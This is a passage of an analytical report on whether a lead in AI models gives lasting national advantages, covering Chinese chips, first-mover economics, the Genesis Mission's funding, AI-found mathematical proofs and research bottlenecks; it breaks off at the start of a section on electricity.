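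China has made quick progress in using its own chips for AI. In June, Chinese chips could run finished models well but struggled with training, which is harder (Feng, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, 2026). The same month, a Huawei-led team said it had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, which means refining it after the main training run (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for users on Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek reportedly also plans to train its next major model, V5, on Huawei chips.

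The export controls probably have both of the effects that people claim, slowing Chinese companies now and pushing them towards Chinese chips. But if Huawei's output falls to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, as in the forecast that Anthropic cites, China could stop needing American chips and still have far less compute than the United States. The argument that controls backfire holds only if Huawei's output grows faster than Nvidia's, and that forecast implies the opposite.

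### What to measure next

The date when a Chinese model reaches an ECI of 161, the estimated level of Mythos Preview, will help show whether the lead lasts. If one gets there by early 2027, despite the new rule and the safeguards against distillation, it would support the view that rivals copy each advance within months. If none has done so by July 2027, the leader is pulling away from the trend. If a lead compounds, the gap in points should also keep growing. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Zhipu's and 14 for Moonshot's, although Anthropic's figure falls to 18 without Mythos Preview.

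DeepSeek's V5 will test the claim about self-sufficiency, though scores on public benchmarks that DeepSeek chooses would be weak evidence either way. If DeepSeek trains the model mainly on Huawei chips and it is no more than about eight months behind on private tests, export controls will have become much less effective. If DeepSeek uses Nvidia chips again for the main training run, or the model is a year behind, the controls will look more effective.

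Critics of racing instead need to know how long the leading companies spend on safety work between finishing a model and using it widely, including inside the company. If the lead grew to a year but the time spent on safety work stayed the same, Aschenbrenner's safety argument for a long lead would fail, even though the race had gone as he hoped.

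## Whether first movers keep the economic gains

A lead of a few months in AI models could still bring economic gains for years if the leader uses the time to win customers or buy up what rivals need. Economists call this a first-mover advantage, a benefit from being first that a later entrant of equal quality would not get. Nearly all the research on it concerns firms, and it shows that going first brings gains much less reliably than people used to think.

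### What a firm gains by going first

The standard account, *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), identified three sources of advantage. A pioneer can stay ahead technically, because its costs fall as it gains experience and it may win patents. It can also take control of scarce inputs, such as the best sites or suppliers. And its customers may face switching costs, such as retraining staff to use a rival's product. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

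Followers also have advantages. They can free-ride on the pioneer's research and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A new generation of technology gives them another chance to enter the market, and the pioneer may be slow to abandon what it has built.

Copying an innovation often costs less than developing it. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites research by Edwin Mansfield in which imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the original cost, and had duplicated 60 percent of them within four years. The average wait before a competitor entered a new market also fell, from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

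First movers in fast-changing technologies have had opposite results. Samsung led several generations of memory chips in a row by reinvesting the high profits it earned early in each one, before rivals caught up. But the European pioneers of 2G mobile networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Those who think a lead compounds expect AI to resemble Samsung's case, because AI generations are also short and the leader can also spend today's profits on the next product.

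### The pioneers that surveys missed

Surveys from the 1970s and 1980s made entering a market first look very profitable, with pioneers holding about 30 percent of their markets on average. But the main databases included only firms that were still in business, and they relied on managers to say whether their own firm was a pioneer. In one database, 52 percent of firms said they were.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used historical records instead. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books, many from the time when each product was new, to find out which firm had sold it first. They covered 50 kinds of product, from chewing gum to video recorders, and had full figures for 36. They also looked at early leaders, the firms with the largest market share when sales began to take off:

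| | Pioneers in earlier surveys | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | about 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market around 1990 | almost half | 11% | 53% |

The surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent, and counting the failures as zero lowers the average to 10 percent. Leaving out failed firms therefore explains about half of the difference from the earlier surveys. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to firms that wrongly identified themselves as pioneers. The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the true pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. They succeeded by committing large resources once they saw an opportunity.

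The result seems to depend more on how a market is defined than on the choice of products, because Golder and Tellis deliberately included some products that favoured pioneers. They count 3M as the pioneer of copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery say Xerox pioneered a separate market for plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis also judged success by market share, not profit, so some of their failed pioneers may have made good money before they failed. A later study by William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

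Lieberman himself now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He is judging firms, though, and a country can keep an industry even if its first firm fails. The personal computer pioneer MITS lost its market to IBM, another American company. But two other American pioneers lost their markets to Japanese companies, Xerox to Sharp in fax machines and Magnavox to Nintendo in video games. So far AI looks more like the personal computer. OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot, and in 2026 Anthropic, also American, overtook it in revenue.

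### How little innovators keep

Even if a country's firms stay ahead, most of the benefit may go to their customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations to society. He compared productivity with profits in US business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Profits would have risen strongly with productivity if innovators had kept the gains, but competition passed nearly all of the gains on to buyers as lower prices. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), a revised version covering major industries, again concluded that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction of the value.

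The estimate combines two numbers. Innovators initially captured about 7 percent of the gain from an innovation, and this extra profit then eroded by about 20 percent a year. In simplified form, if α is the initial share, λ the rate of erosion and r the rate at which future gains are discounted, the innovator's share of the total value is

α × r / (r + λ)

With r at 9 percent, the share is 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2 percent. It is so small because the profit fades within years while users benefit indefinitely.

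A country therefore benefits far more from using an invention than from having made it. Let a be the share of the value that innovators capture and u the leading country's share of worldwide use. If all the innovators live there, the country receives a + (1 − a)u. The United States accounts for roughly a quarter of the world economy, so suppose u is 25 percent. With a at 2.2 percent, the United States would receive about 27 percent of the value and users abroad would receive the other 73 percent. Having invented the technology adds only 1.65 percentage points to what the United States would have received as a user, which is less than it would gain by raising its share of use from 25 to 27 percent.

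Nordhaus's figure is an average across a whole economy, and some companies keep a much larger share of the value they create. Investors seem to expect this of AI developers. Before its planned stock market listing, Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, roughly 22 to 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). Nordhaus warns about such hopes with the "alchemist fallacy" in his title, since an alchemist who could make unlimited gold would soon drive down its price.

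### What AI developers have locked in

American companies collect most of the money spent on AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. An outside estimate for the whole generative AI industry in June was about $175 billion. Every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese laboratories, was below $1 billion at last report. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share.

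Technical leadership explains much of this revenue but is the hardest advantage to keep. The imitators Mansfield studied still paid about two thirds of the original cost, whereas Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with a small fraction of the compute. Rapid improvement also helps followers. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* tested a model on 36 kinds of product and found that pioneers did worse where buyers cared most about quality and where later entrants could use better technology. AI buyers care a lot about quality, and new entrants have better technology to use every few months.

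Scarce inputs offer better protection. According to Caixin, private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's. That overstates the difference, because Chinese state funds also invested $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. Much of the American money is going into compute. According to the company's amended filing, Anthropic alone has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

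Such contracts keep capacity away from rivals while chips are scarce, but they become a burden if compute gets cheap or demand falls short. They also give the United States less control than their size implies. The most advanced chips still come mostly from Taiwan, and America's share of leading chip production should reach only about 28 percent by 2032, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI's Economic Winners*. The article also estimates that 37 percent of top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations, compared with 32 percent for American ones.

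Customers can easily switch from one AI company to another. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of text and data its models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A customer that pays by use can send its next job to another company. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* describes developers moving back to OpenAI for GPT-5.5 in 2026, when heavy demand made Claude less reliable and Anthropic tightened its limits.

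Anthropic's net revenue retention was nevertheless about 900 percent in September, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This could mean that they have built their work around Claude and would find it hard to leave. It could equally mean that AI had become more useful and they were spending more with every supplier. Telling these explanations apart would require seeing whether customers stayed during a period when Anthropic's models were clearly worse than a rival's.

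Price cuts have been modest so far. Contractual discounts and the reductions that came with new models cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, revenue would have been about 3.5 percent higher than the $17 billion it reported. Customers may be getting a much better deal than this implies, because a new model sold at the old price can do more.

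Revenue also differs from the extra profit that Nordhaus measured. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The loss included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, and by the company's own adjusted measure it made a profit equal to 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent. Much of what customers pay goes to suppliers of computing power. Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. For now, the owners of scarce chips and data centres may be gaining more from the boom than the companies that build the models.

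### Chinese models abroad

The American lead is even larger in worldwide use of chatbots, but it is less secure than it looks because people evidently switch quickly between American and Chinese models. A RAND study summarised in the CFR article counted visits to the main American and Chinese chatbot sites from 135 countries. DeepSeek's R1 raised the Chinese share by ten percentage points in two months, to 13 percent. By August 2025 that share had fallen to around 6 percent, and American models had 93 percent. Use of Chinese models increased most in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America.

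These figures leave out the most important use of open-weight models, because a company that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers doesn't visit a Chinese website. It may not pay Alibaba anything either, which helps explain why Chinese laboratories earn so little. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes China as betting on scale, with cheap, "good enough" models bringing it data, influence over standards and political leverage in developing countries. That may work, but at present most of the economic value of a free model goes to whoever runs it. Free models also limit what American companies can charge for their own.

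### Countries without a frontier model

A country can gain from AI without building a frontier model. Microsoft estimates that 16.3 percent of people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the heaviest users, while the United States came 24th. The Stanford index puts adoption at 53 percent of the population, so estimates depend on the method, but Singapore's adoption is high in both. Singapore invested early in fast internet and digital training, and it can buy American models or run Chinese ones.

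Some countries profit from the race by supplying essential equipment and materials. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require, and Japan produces roughly 90 percent of certain essential materials. These positions look more durable than a lead in AI models, because years of effort have not produced a substitute for ASML's machines. But they depend on open trade, and the 2026 war with Iran raised energy and shipping costs and disrupted supplies of Qatari helium, which chipmakers need.

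Most of Europe has to rely on using AI well, but so far its use is uneven. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 27 percent did not use AI and only 7 percent used it significantly. Romanian businesses adopt AI at an eighth of the Danish rate. India has skilled workers and a national system for digital identity and payments that could deliver AI services to most of its population, but it has very few data centres and needs a better electricity grid. Poor countries are even worse off, with less than 0.1 percent of the world's rented data-centre capacity.

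Relying on foreign models carries a political risk because the supplier's government could cut off access, or threaten to in a trade dispute. France is already phasing out some Microsoft products in its public services. An open-weight model is a useful backup even for a country that normally buys something better, since nobody can withdraw a model already running on the country's own machines.

### Selling labour itself

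The history of dishwashers and fax machines may be a poor guide if AI can do most of the work people are paid for. Wages make up more than half of income in most rich economies, and a few American companies might collect a large part of those wages. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye, who call it a very naive extrapolation. But revenue growth has sped up in 2026, at a size where growth in most industries would have slowed.

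What a company can charge depends on its rivals as well as on the value of the work. Suppose an AI can do a job worth $60,000 a year to an employer, and the computing costs $6,000. A rival with spare capacity would sell its own model for little more than that cost:

| What the best rival model can do | Most the leader can charge | What the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None of the job | $60,000 | $0 |
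| Work worth $50,000 | $16,000 | $44,000 |
| The whole job equally well | $6,000 | $54,000 |

The leader can charge its closest rival's price plus whatever the difference between their models is worth to the buyer. Selling AI labour therefore does not by itself make a company rich. If several companies can supply that labour, most of the gain goes to employers and then, where employers compete, to their customers. The workers who lose their jobs may be in a different country from the employers and customers who gain.

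This leaves two ways the leader could keep a large share. First, each new generation of models might do jobs that no earlier model could do. The leader would then have a monopoly on those jobs until rivals caught up, and a new monopoly with the next generation. Even a lead that stayed at eight months could remain profitable as long as new kinds of work opened up, much as Samsung's did. You and Bye leave open whether each step in capability brings new customers or whether demand for AI in general will level off.

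The other is a shortage of compute. The calculation assumes that rivals have enough chips to serve every buyer. If they don't, prices stay high even when the models are equally good, and the profit goes to whoever owns chips and data centres. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the United States would receive much of that profit, while China's open weights would be less of a threat because few buyers could run them at scale. I don't think we can be confident either way, because high prices would also give everyone a strong reason to build more chips.

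The size of the economic gains is just as uncertain. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, or almost 20 percent over a decade. The two measures of productivity differ, but not by enough to explain a thirtyfold gap. Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, because it predates AI agents that can finish a day's work.

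### Signs of a lasting national gain

The price of a fixed level of AI ability is better evidence of a durable advantage than rising revenue at American laboratories, because a company can grow very fast while passing nearly all the value to its customers. If companies can still charge well above the cost of computing a year after rivals match a model, customers are locked in or compute is scarce. If the price falls close to cost within months, the innovators are keeping very little of the value, as Nordhaus found for earlier technologies.

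Profits should be counted after subtracting the cost of training the next model, since a developer that stops training will soon have nothing special to sell. It would also help to know how much of the profit comes from abroad, because foreign customers' spending is a gain for the United States as a whole, while profit from American customers mostly moves money within the country.

For adoption, the useful comparison is between the United States and rich countries that have access to the same models but build no frontier models themselves. If American productivity grew clearly faster than Singapore's or Denmark's because of AI, having the laboratories at home would be worth a good deal. If productivity sped up equally in all three, the benefit would come from using AI, wherever it was made. A few years of faster American growth would not settle the question, because the pioneers that Boulding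 and Christen studied were more profitable than their followers for over a decade before the followers overtook them.

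## Whether a lead in AI becomes a lead in science

Scientific discoveries contribute to economic growth and military strength, so a country that could turn better AI models into faster science would gain in both. The US government is trying to do this through the Genesis Mission, and in 2026 American companies used AI to solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. This doesn't necessarily mean the United States is pulling ahead in science as a whole, because most sciences need experiments as well as ideas, and scientists publish much of what they find, which other countries can then use.

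### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), places the mission within "a race for global technology dominance" and compares it to the Manhattan Project. Trump put the Department of Energy in charge, which makes sense because the department runs 17 national laboratories with supercomputers, particle accelerators and decades of research data.

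The department's main job is to build a shared platform that joins these assets into a loop. For example, an AI agent might propose new alloys. A model trained on scientific data would predict their properties, a supercomputer would simulate the most promising ones, and a robotic laboratory would make and test them. The results would then improve the model. The order gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one problem.

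Two projects supply most of the software. The American Science Cloud connects models, data and computing across the laboratories, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium builds the models. In December 2025, the Cloud received $40 million and the Consortium received $30 million, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), an article for the American Institute of Physics.

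The mission's best-known goal, which the department added soon after the order, is to "double the productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade. That requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year. In July 2026 the White House described the aim as doubling research "output", which is easier because a country can double its output by spending twice as much.

Nobody has settled how to measure either version. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, told Congress that he would look at computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, how well the models solve problems and how many scientists use them. All of these could improve even if scientists made no additional discoveries.

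In February 2026 the department announced the problems the mission should work on. The 26 problems in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) include designing materials in months instead of decades, finding new quantum algorithms and building laboratories that run their own experiments, along with several energy projects. The list predates the mission, and slides published by Argonne National Laboratory (2026) trace it to 134 proposals that parts of the department submitted in late 2024. Reviewers cut these to 33 and then merged them into 26.

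### New money and old

In July the mission grew from one department's programme into a government-wide one. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies and adds problems such as the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer and the design of weapons components. These additions brought the number of challenges to 33, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

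The White House did not break down the $5 billion. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) gives figures for several contributors, and Skinner (2026) adds the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research. The largest of the first 278 awards, for nuclear energy, is $60 million over three years, which AIP puts at about a fifth of the total. The 278 projects therefore share roughly $300 million, not up to $5 billion, as Skinner states, and the other 277 get less than $1 million each on average.

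| Part of the mission | Amount | How new the money is |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and models, December 2025 | $320 million | Mixed. The department had opened some of the competitions in 2024. |
| First 278 projects, July 2026 | about $300 million | Mostly from the department's ordinary research budgets. |
| Defense Department | over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027 | The larger part depended on a 2027 budget that Congress had not passed in July. |
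| NSF's remotely operated laboratories | $400 million over four years | A new award, from an agency whose total budget the president wants to cut by more than half. |
| Interior Department | about $110 million | Includes fiscal 2025, which ended almost two months before the order. |
| Companies and other partners | over $800 million | From outside the government, but partly in computing credits and access to models. |

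The federal amounts in the table come to about $2.6 billion, roughly half of what the White House announced. That total excludes the last row, whose value depends on how one prices donated computing time. Google's $40 million, for instance, consists of AI use and cloud credits, which cost Google less to provide than a customer would pay for them.

Most of the money for the platform and the first projects came from the Energy Department's regular budget, including work it was already funding, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) says about 10 percent of the existing research budgets in the department's Office of Science was redirected. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (November 2026). The disagreement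 may be partly about what counts as diverting funds. An official can say that the money still pays for physics, even though a physicist who doesn't use AI can no longer apply for it.

The clearest case of new money is the $265 million in the budget act of July 2025, though Congress approved it four months before the mission existed. The act gave $150 million to the Energy Department for work towards self-improving scientific models and $115 million to the agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

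The administration's plans for 2027 also move more money than they add. In the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, AI spending would rise from $889 million to $1.97 billion. A new Office of AI and Quantum accounts for $1.2 billion of the new total, and without it spending would fall by about 13 percent. The $1.2 billion, largely for three AI supercomputers, would come from funds Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects, according to Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*.

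The same request would cut the Office of Science by 13 percent. It would also cut the NSF from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Liu's *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026). Congress may refuse, and AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee has already proposed a 1 percent increase for the Office of Science. Gil says that for the mission to last, Congress must spend more on science and write the mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

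### A year of results

By October the Genesis Mission had 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger ones that will share $159 million. One team will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can learn from it. Another will combine AI with supercomputer calculations of how the basic particles of matter behave.

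Most of the scientific results are still to come. The smaller grants run for nine months, and each team has to give a numerical estimate of how much AI improves its workflow. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* explains that officials use these estimates to decide who may compete for a grant of $6 million to $15 million. Teams chosen in July 2026 would not normally finish before spring 2027.

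The early uses are practical improvements. At Savannah River National Laboratory, researchers are using AI to predict the gases that escape when engineers turn nuclear waste into glass, so that the process can run longer between stoppages. This could save a lot of money, but it would not change a country's position in science. So far the mission has mainly produced shared computing, data and a large group of scientists with a reason to use AI. That is reasonable one year into a ten-year plan, but the promise to double productivity remains untested.

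### China, the European Union and Britain

China started earlier, when its science ministry and main funder of basic research launched a joint AI-for-science programme in March 2023. The AI Plus plan puts science and technology first among six areas. It calls for large scientific models, shared datasets and AI upgrades to major research facilities, which are much the same components as those of the Genesis platform.

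CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* describes China as keeping pace with the United States, and in some areas outpacing it, in scientific publications, research facilities, researcher training and "AI-enabled discovery platforms". Kratsios, the White House science adviser, partly agrees. He told a House committee in July that the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower", according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). At the same hearing Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration's treatment of universities and research grants was strengthening China's position.

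The European programmes are each smaller than the Energy Department's first round of project grants. In November 2025 the European Commission began a pilot called RAISE, with €107 million to bring together computing power, data and researchers. Britain published an AI for Science Strategy in the same month, backed by up to £137 million. But European scientists can buy access to the same American models as their American colleagues, so they start from a much better position than you would expect from their budgets.

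### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence that better models produce discoveries comes from companies, not government programmes. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

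In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central questions in mathematical analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only the year before. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

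These results are unusually good evidence because OpenAI put both of its proofs into a form that a computer can check line by line, so nobody has to trust the company. Effort alone doesn't explain the results, since many of the world's best mathematicians had worked on the same problems for decades. Outsiders don't know how often such attempts fail, because companies have little reason to announce the problems their agents could not solve.

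A lead in models probably matters a great deal in science, judging by how far Kimi K3 trailed on very hard mathematics problems. Compute also matters, though perhaps less. The Navier–Stokes search used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work by one agent. A rival with an equally good model but only a seventh as many agents, roughly the ratio of Chinese to American compute, would need about 26 days instead of four if the work divided up as easily. That three-week delay is short for a problem that had been open for generations, so for a single result of this kind, the quality of the model matters more than the number of chips.

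### Who benefits from a published proof

Once a proof is public, a mathematician in Shanghai can use it as freely as one in San Francisco, without access to the model that found it. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and that the company published it on 26 October, so OpenAI had the result to itself for eight days. OpenAI's share of the proof's value should be smaller than the 2 percent that Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general, because nobody can patent a theorem or charge for its use.

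Publication can also help rivals build better models. A proof that a computer can check is good training material, since it contains no errors and every step is explicit. Even learning that someone has solved a problem is useful, because others then know that the search is worth the effort.

The discoverer keeps the reputation, which may attract researchers and customers. Mathematicians care about it too. Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with much help from AI, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Terence Tao (2026) discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. Two groups were close to the same discovery at the same time, so neither could have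 kept it exclusive for long by staying silent.

The discoverer also keeps the model and the knowledge of how to use it, so it can start on the next problem before others do. It can also choose not to publish, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December with weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography. For most of science, though, secrecy would defeat the purpose. A drug company has to describe a molecule to patent it, and a mathematician gains no reputation from a theorem nobody else has seen. A country can gain an advantage from published science only by using it faster than others do, so Ding's argument about diffusion applies here too.

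### Hours saved and experiments waiting

Mathematics is a special case because it needs no laboratory. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists about how AI had changed their work. They reported that it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half said they used it every day.

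Saving seven hours a week is a large gain, but it doesn't come close to doubling a scientist's productivity. A scientist who works 45 hours a week and spends the saved time on equally useful research would produce about 18 percent more. The true gain could be lower, since people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and two of the organisations behind the survey belong to a company that sells AI.

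About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when the early stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. For example, a chemist can now get fifty plausible ideas in an afternoon, but the laboratory may still be able to test only two a week.

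A growing backlog of hypotheses can be partly good, because a laboratory with fifty ideas to choose from should end up testing better ones. That holds only if the scientist or the model can identify the best ideas.

### How much a better model adds

The arithmetic behind the bottleneck is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also applies to its own research. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

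1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI can speed up 60 percent of a research process, such as reading, planning, simulation and data analysis, while the other 40 percent is laboratory work. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the whole process runs 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast, that rises to about 2.5. The second tenfold increase in AI speed therefore makes the whole process only about 13 percent faster.

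In the example above, a country whose AI did its 60 percent of the work a thousand times as fast would be only about 15 percent ahead of one whose AI did it ten times as fast. Yet Gil warned Congress that if an adversary adopted AI in science faster, "they won't be 10% better. They'll be 1,000x better". Speed-ups of that size do occur, but in single steps, such as replacing a slow simulation with a trained model.

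The result changes if laboratories get faster too:

| Speed of the other 40 percent | Whole process with a tenfold AI | Whole process with a hundredfold AI | What the better AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 13% |
| Doubled | 3.8 | 4.9 | 26% |
| Five times as fast | 7.1 | 11.6 | 63% |
| Ten times as fast | 10 | 21.7 | 117% |

Better AI and faster laboratories increase each other's value, so a country that automates its laboratories gets more out of the same lead in models. By the same calculation, a follower with the tenfold AI would match a rival with the hundredfold AI and ordinary laboratories if the follower's laboratories worked about 16 percent faster. China's large research facilities could plausibly give it an advantage of that size in some fields.

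The 60 percent figure is invented, and the true share varies widely between fields. A better model might also choose experiments well enough to halve the number a laboratory needs, which would have the same effect as doubling the laboratory's speed. In that case, better AI could do more than the table shows. The Genesis projects could find out whether models have that kind of judgement in chemistry or biology, which would be one of their most useful results.

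### Where a lead in models converts

A lead in AI most clearly becomes a lead in results in mathematics and much of software. In mathematics, AI can do almost all of the work, including the checking. If AI speeds up 99 percent of the process, then making that part a hundred times as fast instead of ten makes the whole process about five and a half times as fast. Much of software is similar because a computer can run a program and measure the result within minutes. This helps explain how quickly Anthropic's models got better at speeding up the company's test program.

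Mathematics and software differ in how long a lead lasts. Mathematicians publish their results, so advances reach other countries within days. A company can keep its software private, and the software that matters most to the race is the code for training better AI. Software may therefore be the only field in which a lead in AI models quickly becomes a lead in the field and stays with the leader, as those who believe AI leads compound would predict.

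Chemistry, materials science and biology depend much more on equipment and data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, worked because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and putting them in a public database. Most fields have no comparable database. Gil called data "the heart of the equation" and told Congress that the mission would have to prepare data for models one field at a time.

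The Genesis Mission may create a lasting advantage through its data and laboratories. Chinese developers can distil an American model, but they cannot copy government datasets or robotic laboratories that they have no access to. The mission plans to train models on veterans' medical records and on more than 150 petabytes of space data. NSF's $400 million will pay for 20 laboratories that researchers can program remotely, at about $20 million each. If the bottleneck arithmetic is roughly right, these laboratories would add more to the value of a good model than another supercomputer would.

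Some steps will stay slow even if laboratories are automated. A better model for designing drugs does not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. A new material has no effect on national power until factories can make it cheaply in large quantities. China has far more factory robots than the United States, so it could easily be the country that builds an industry from an American discovery.

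The planned budget cuts could also offset gains from AI. If research output changes in proportion to spending, a 13 percent cut to ordinary research would cancel the 13 percent gain from a tenfold better AI. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office, told Liu that he welcomed the Genesis grants but worried about the proposed cut to the NSF. His concern seems justified, because people trained outside AI run most of the experiments that models need.

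### How a national gap would show itself

A better way to compare countries' scientific progress would be to count results that take physical work to confirm, such as new materials that other laboratories have made or drugs that have passed clinical trials. Counts of papers will not show whether countries are diverging, because AI has made papers much easier to write. The time between a hypothesis and its test would show whether testing is becoming less of a bottleneck.

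Britain makes a useful comparison because its scientists use the same models as Americans. If American laboratory science advances faster than British science, the likely causes are differences in laboratories, data and money. If both advance faster than Chinese science, the lead in models is probably the cause. If Chinese scientists keep pace using models that are some months older, a lead of that length matters little outside mathematics and software.

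The Energy Department could also measure how much its money and platform add by comparing the teams it only just chose with those it only just turned down over the next three or four years. There must be many near misses, because its call for projects drew the largest response in the department's history. Officials would need to start collecting the data now, before the unsuccessful teams find other sources of AI and computing power.

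## Electricity as a limit on the race and energy technology as a prize

Every AI chip needs electricity, and China generates more than twice as much of it as the United States. This advantage hasn't yet let China catch up, because a country short of chips has little use for extra power, but many people expect that it will. Energy technology is also a prize in the race, since better reactors, batteries and solar panels would help the whole economy. China has a head start here too, because it already makes most of the equipment.

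### Two electricity systems

The United States generates roughly 4,400 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, and China more than 10,000. A large nuclear reactor with a steady output of one gigawatt produces 8.76 TWh a year.

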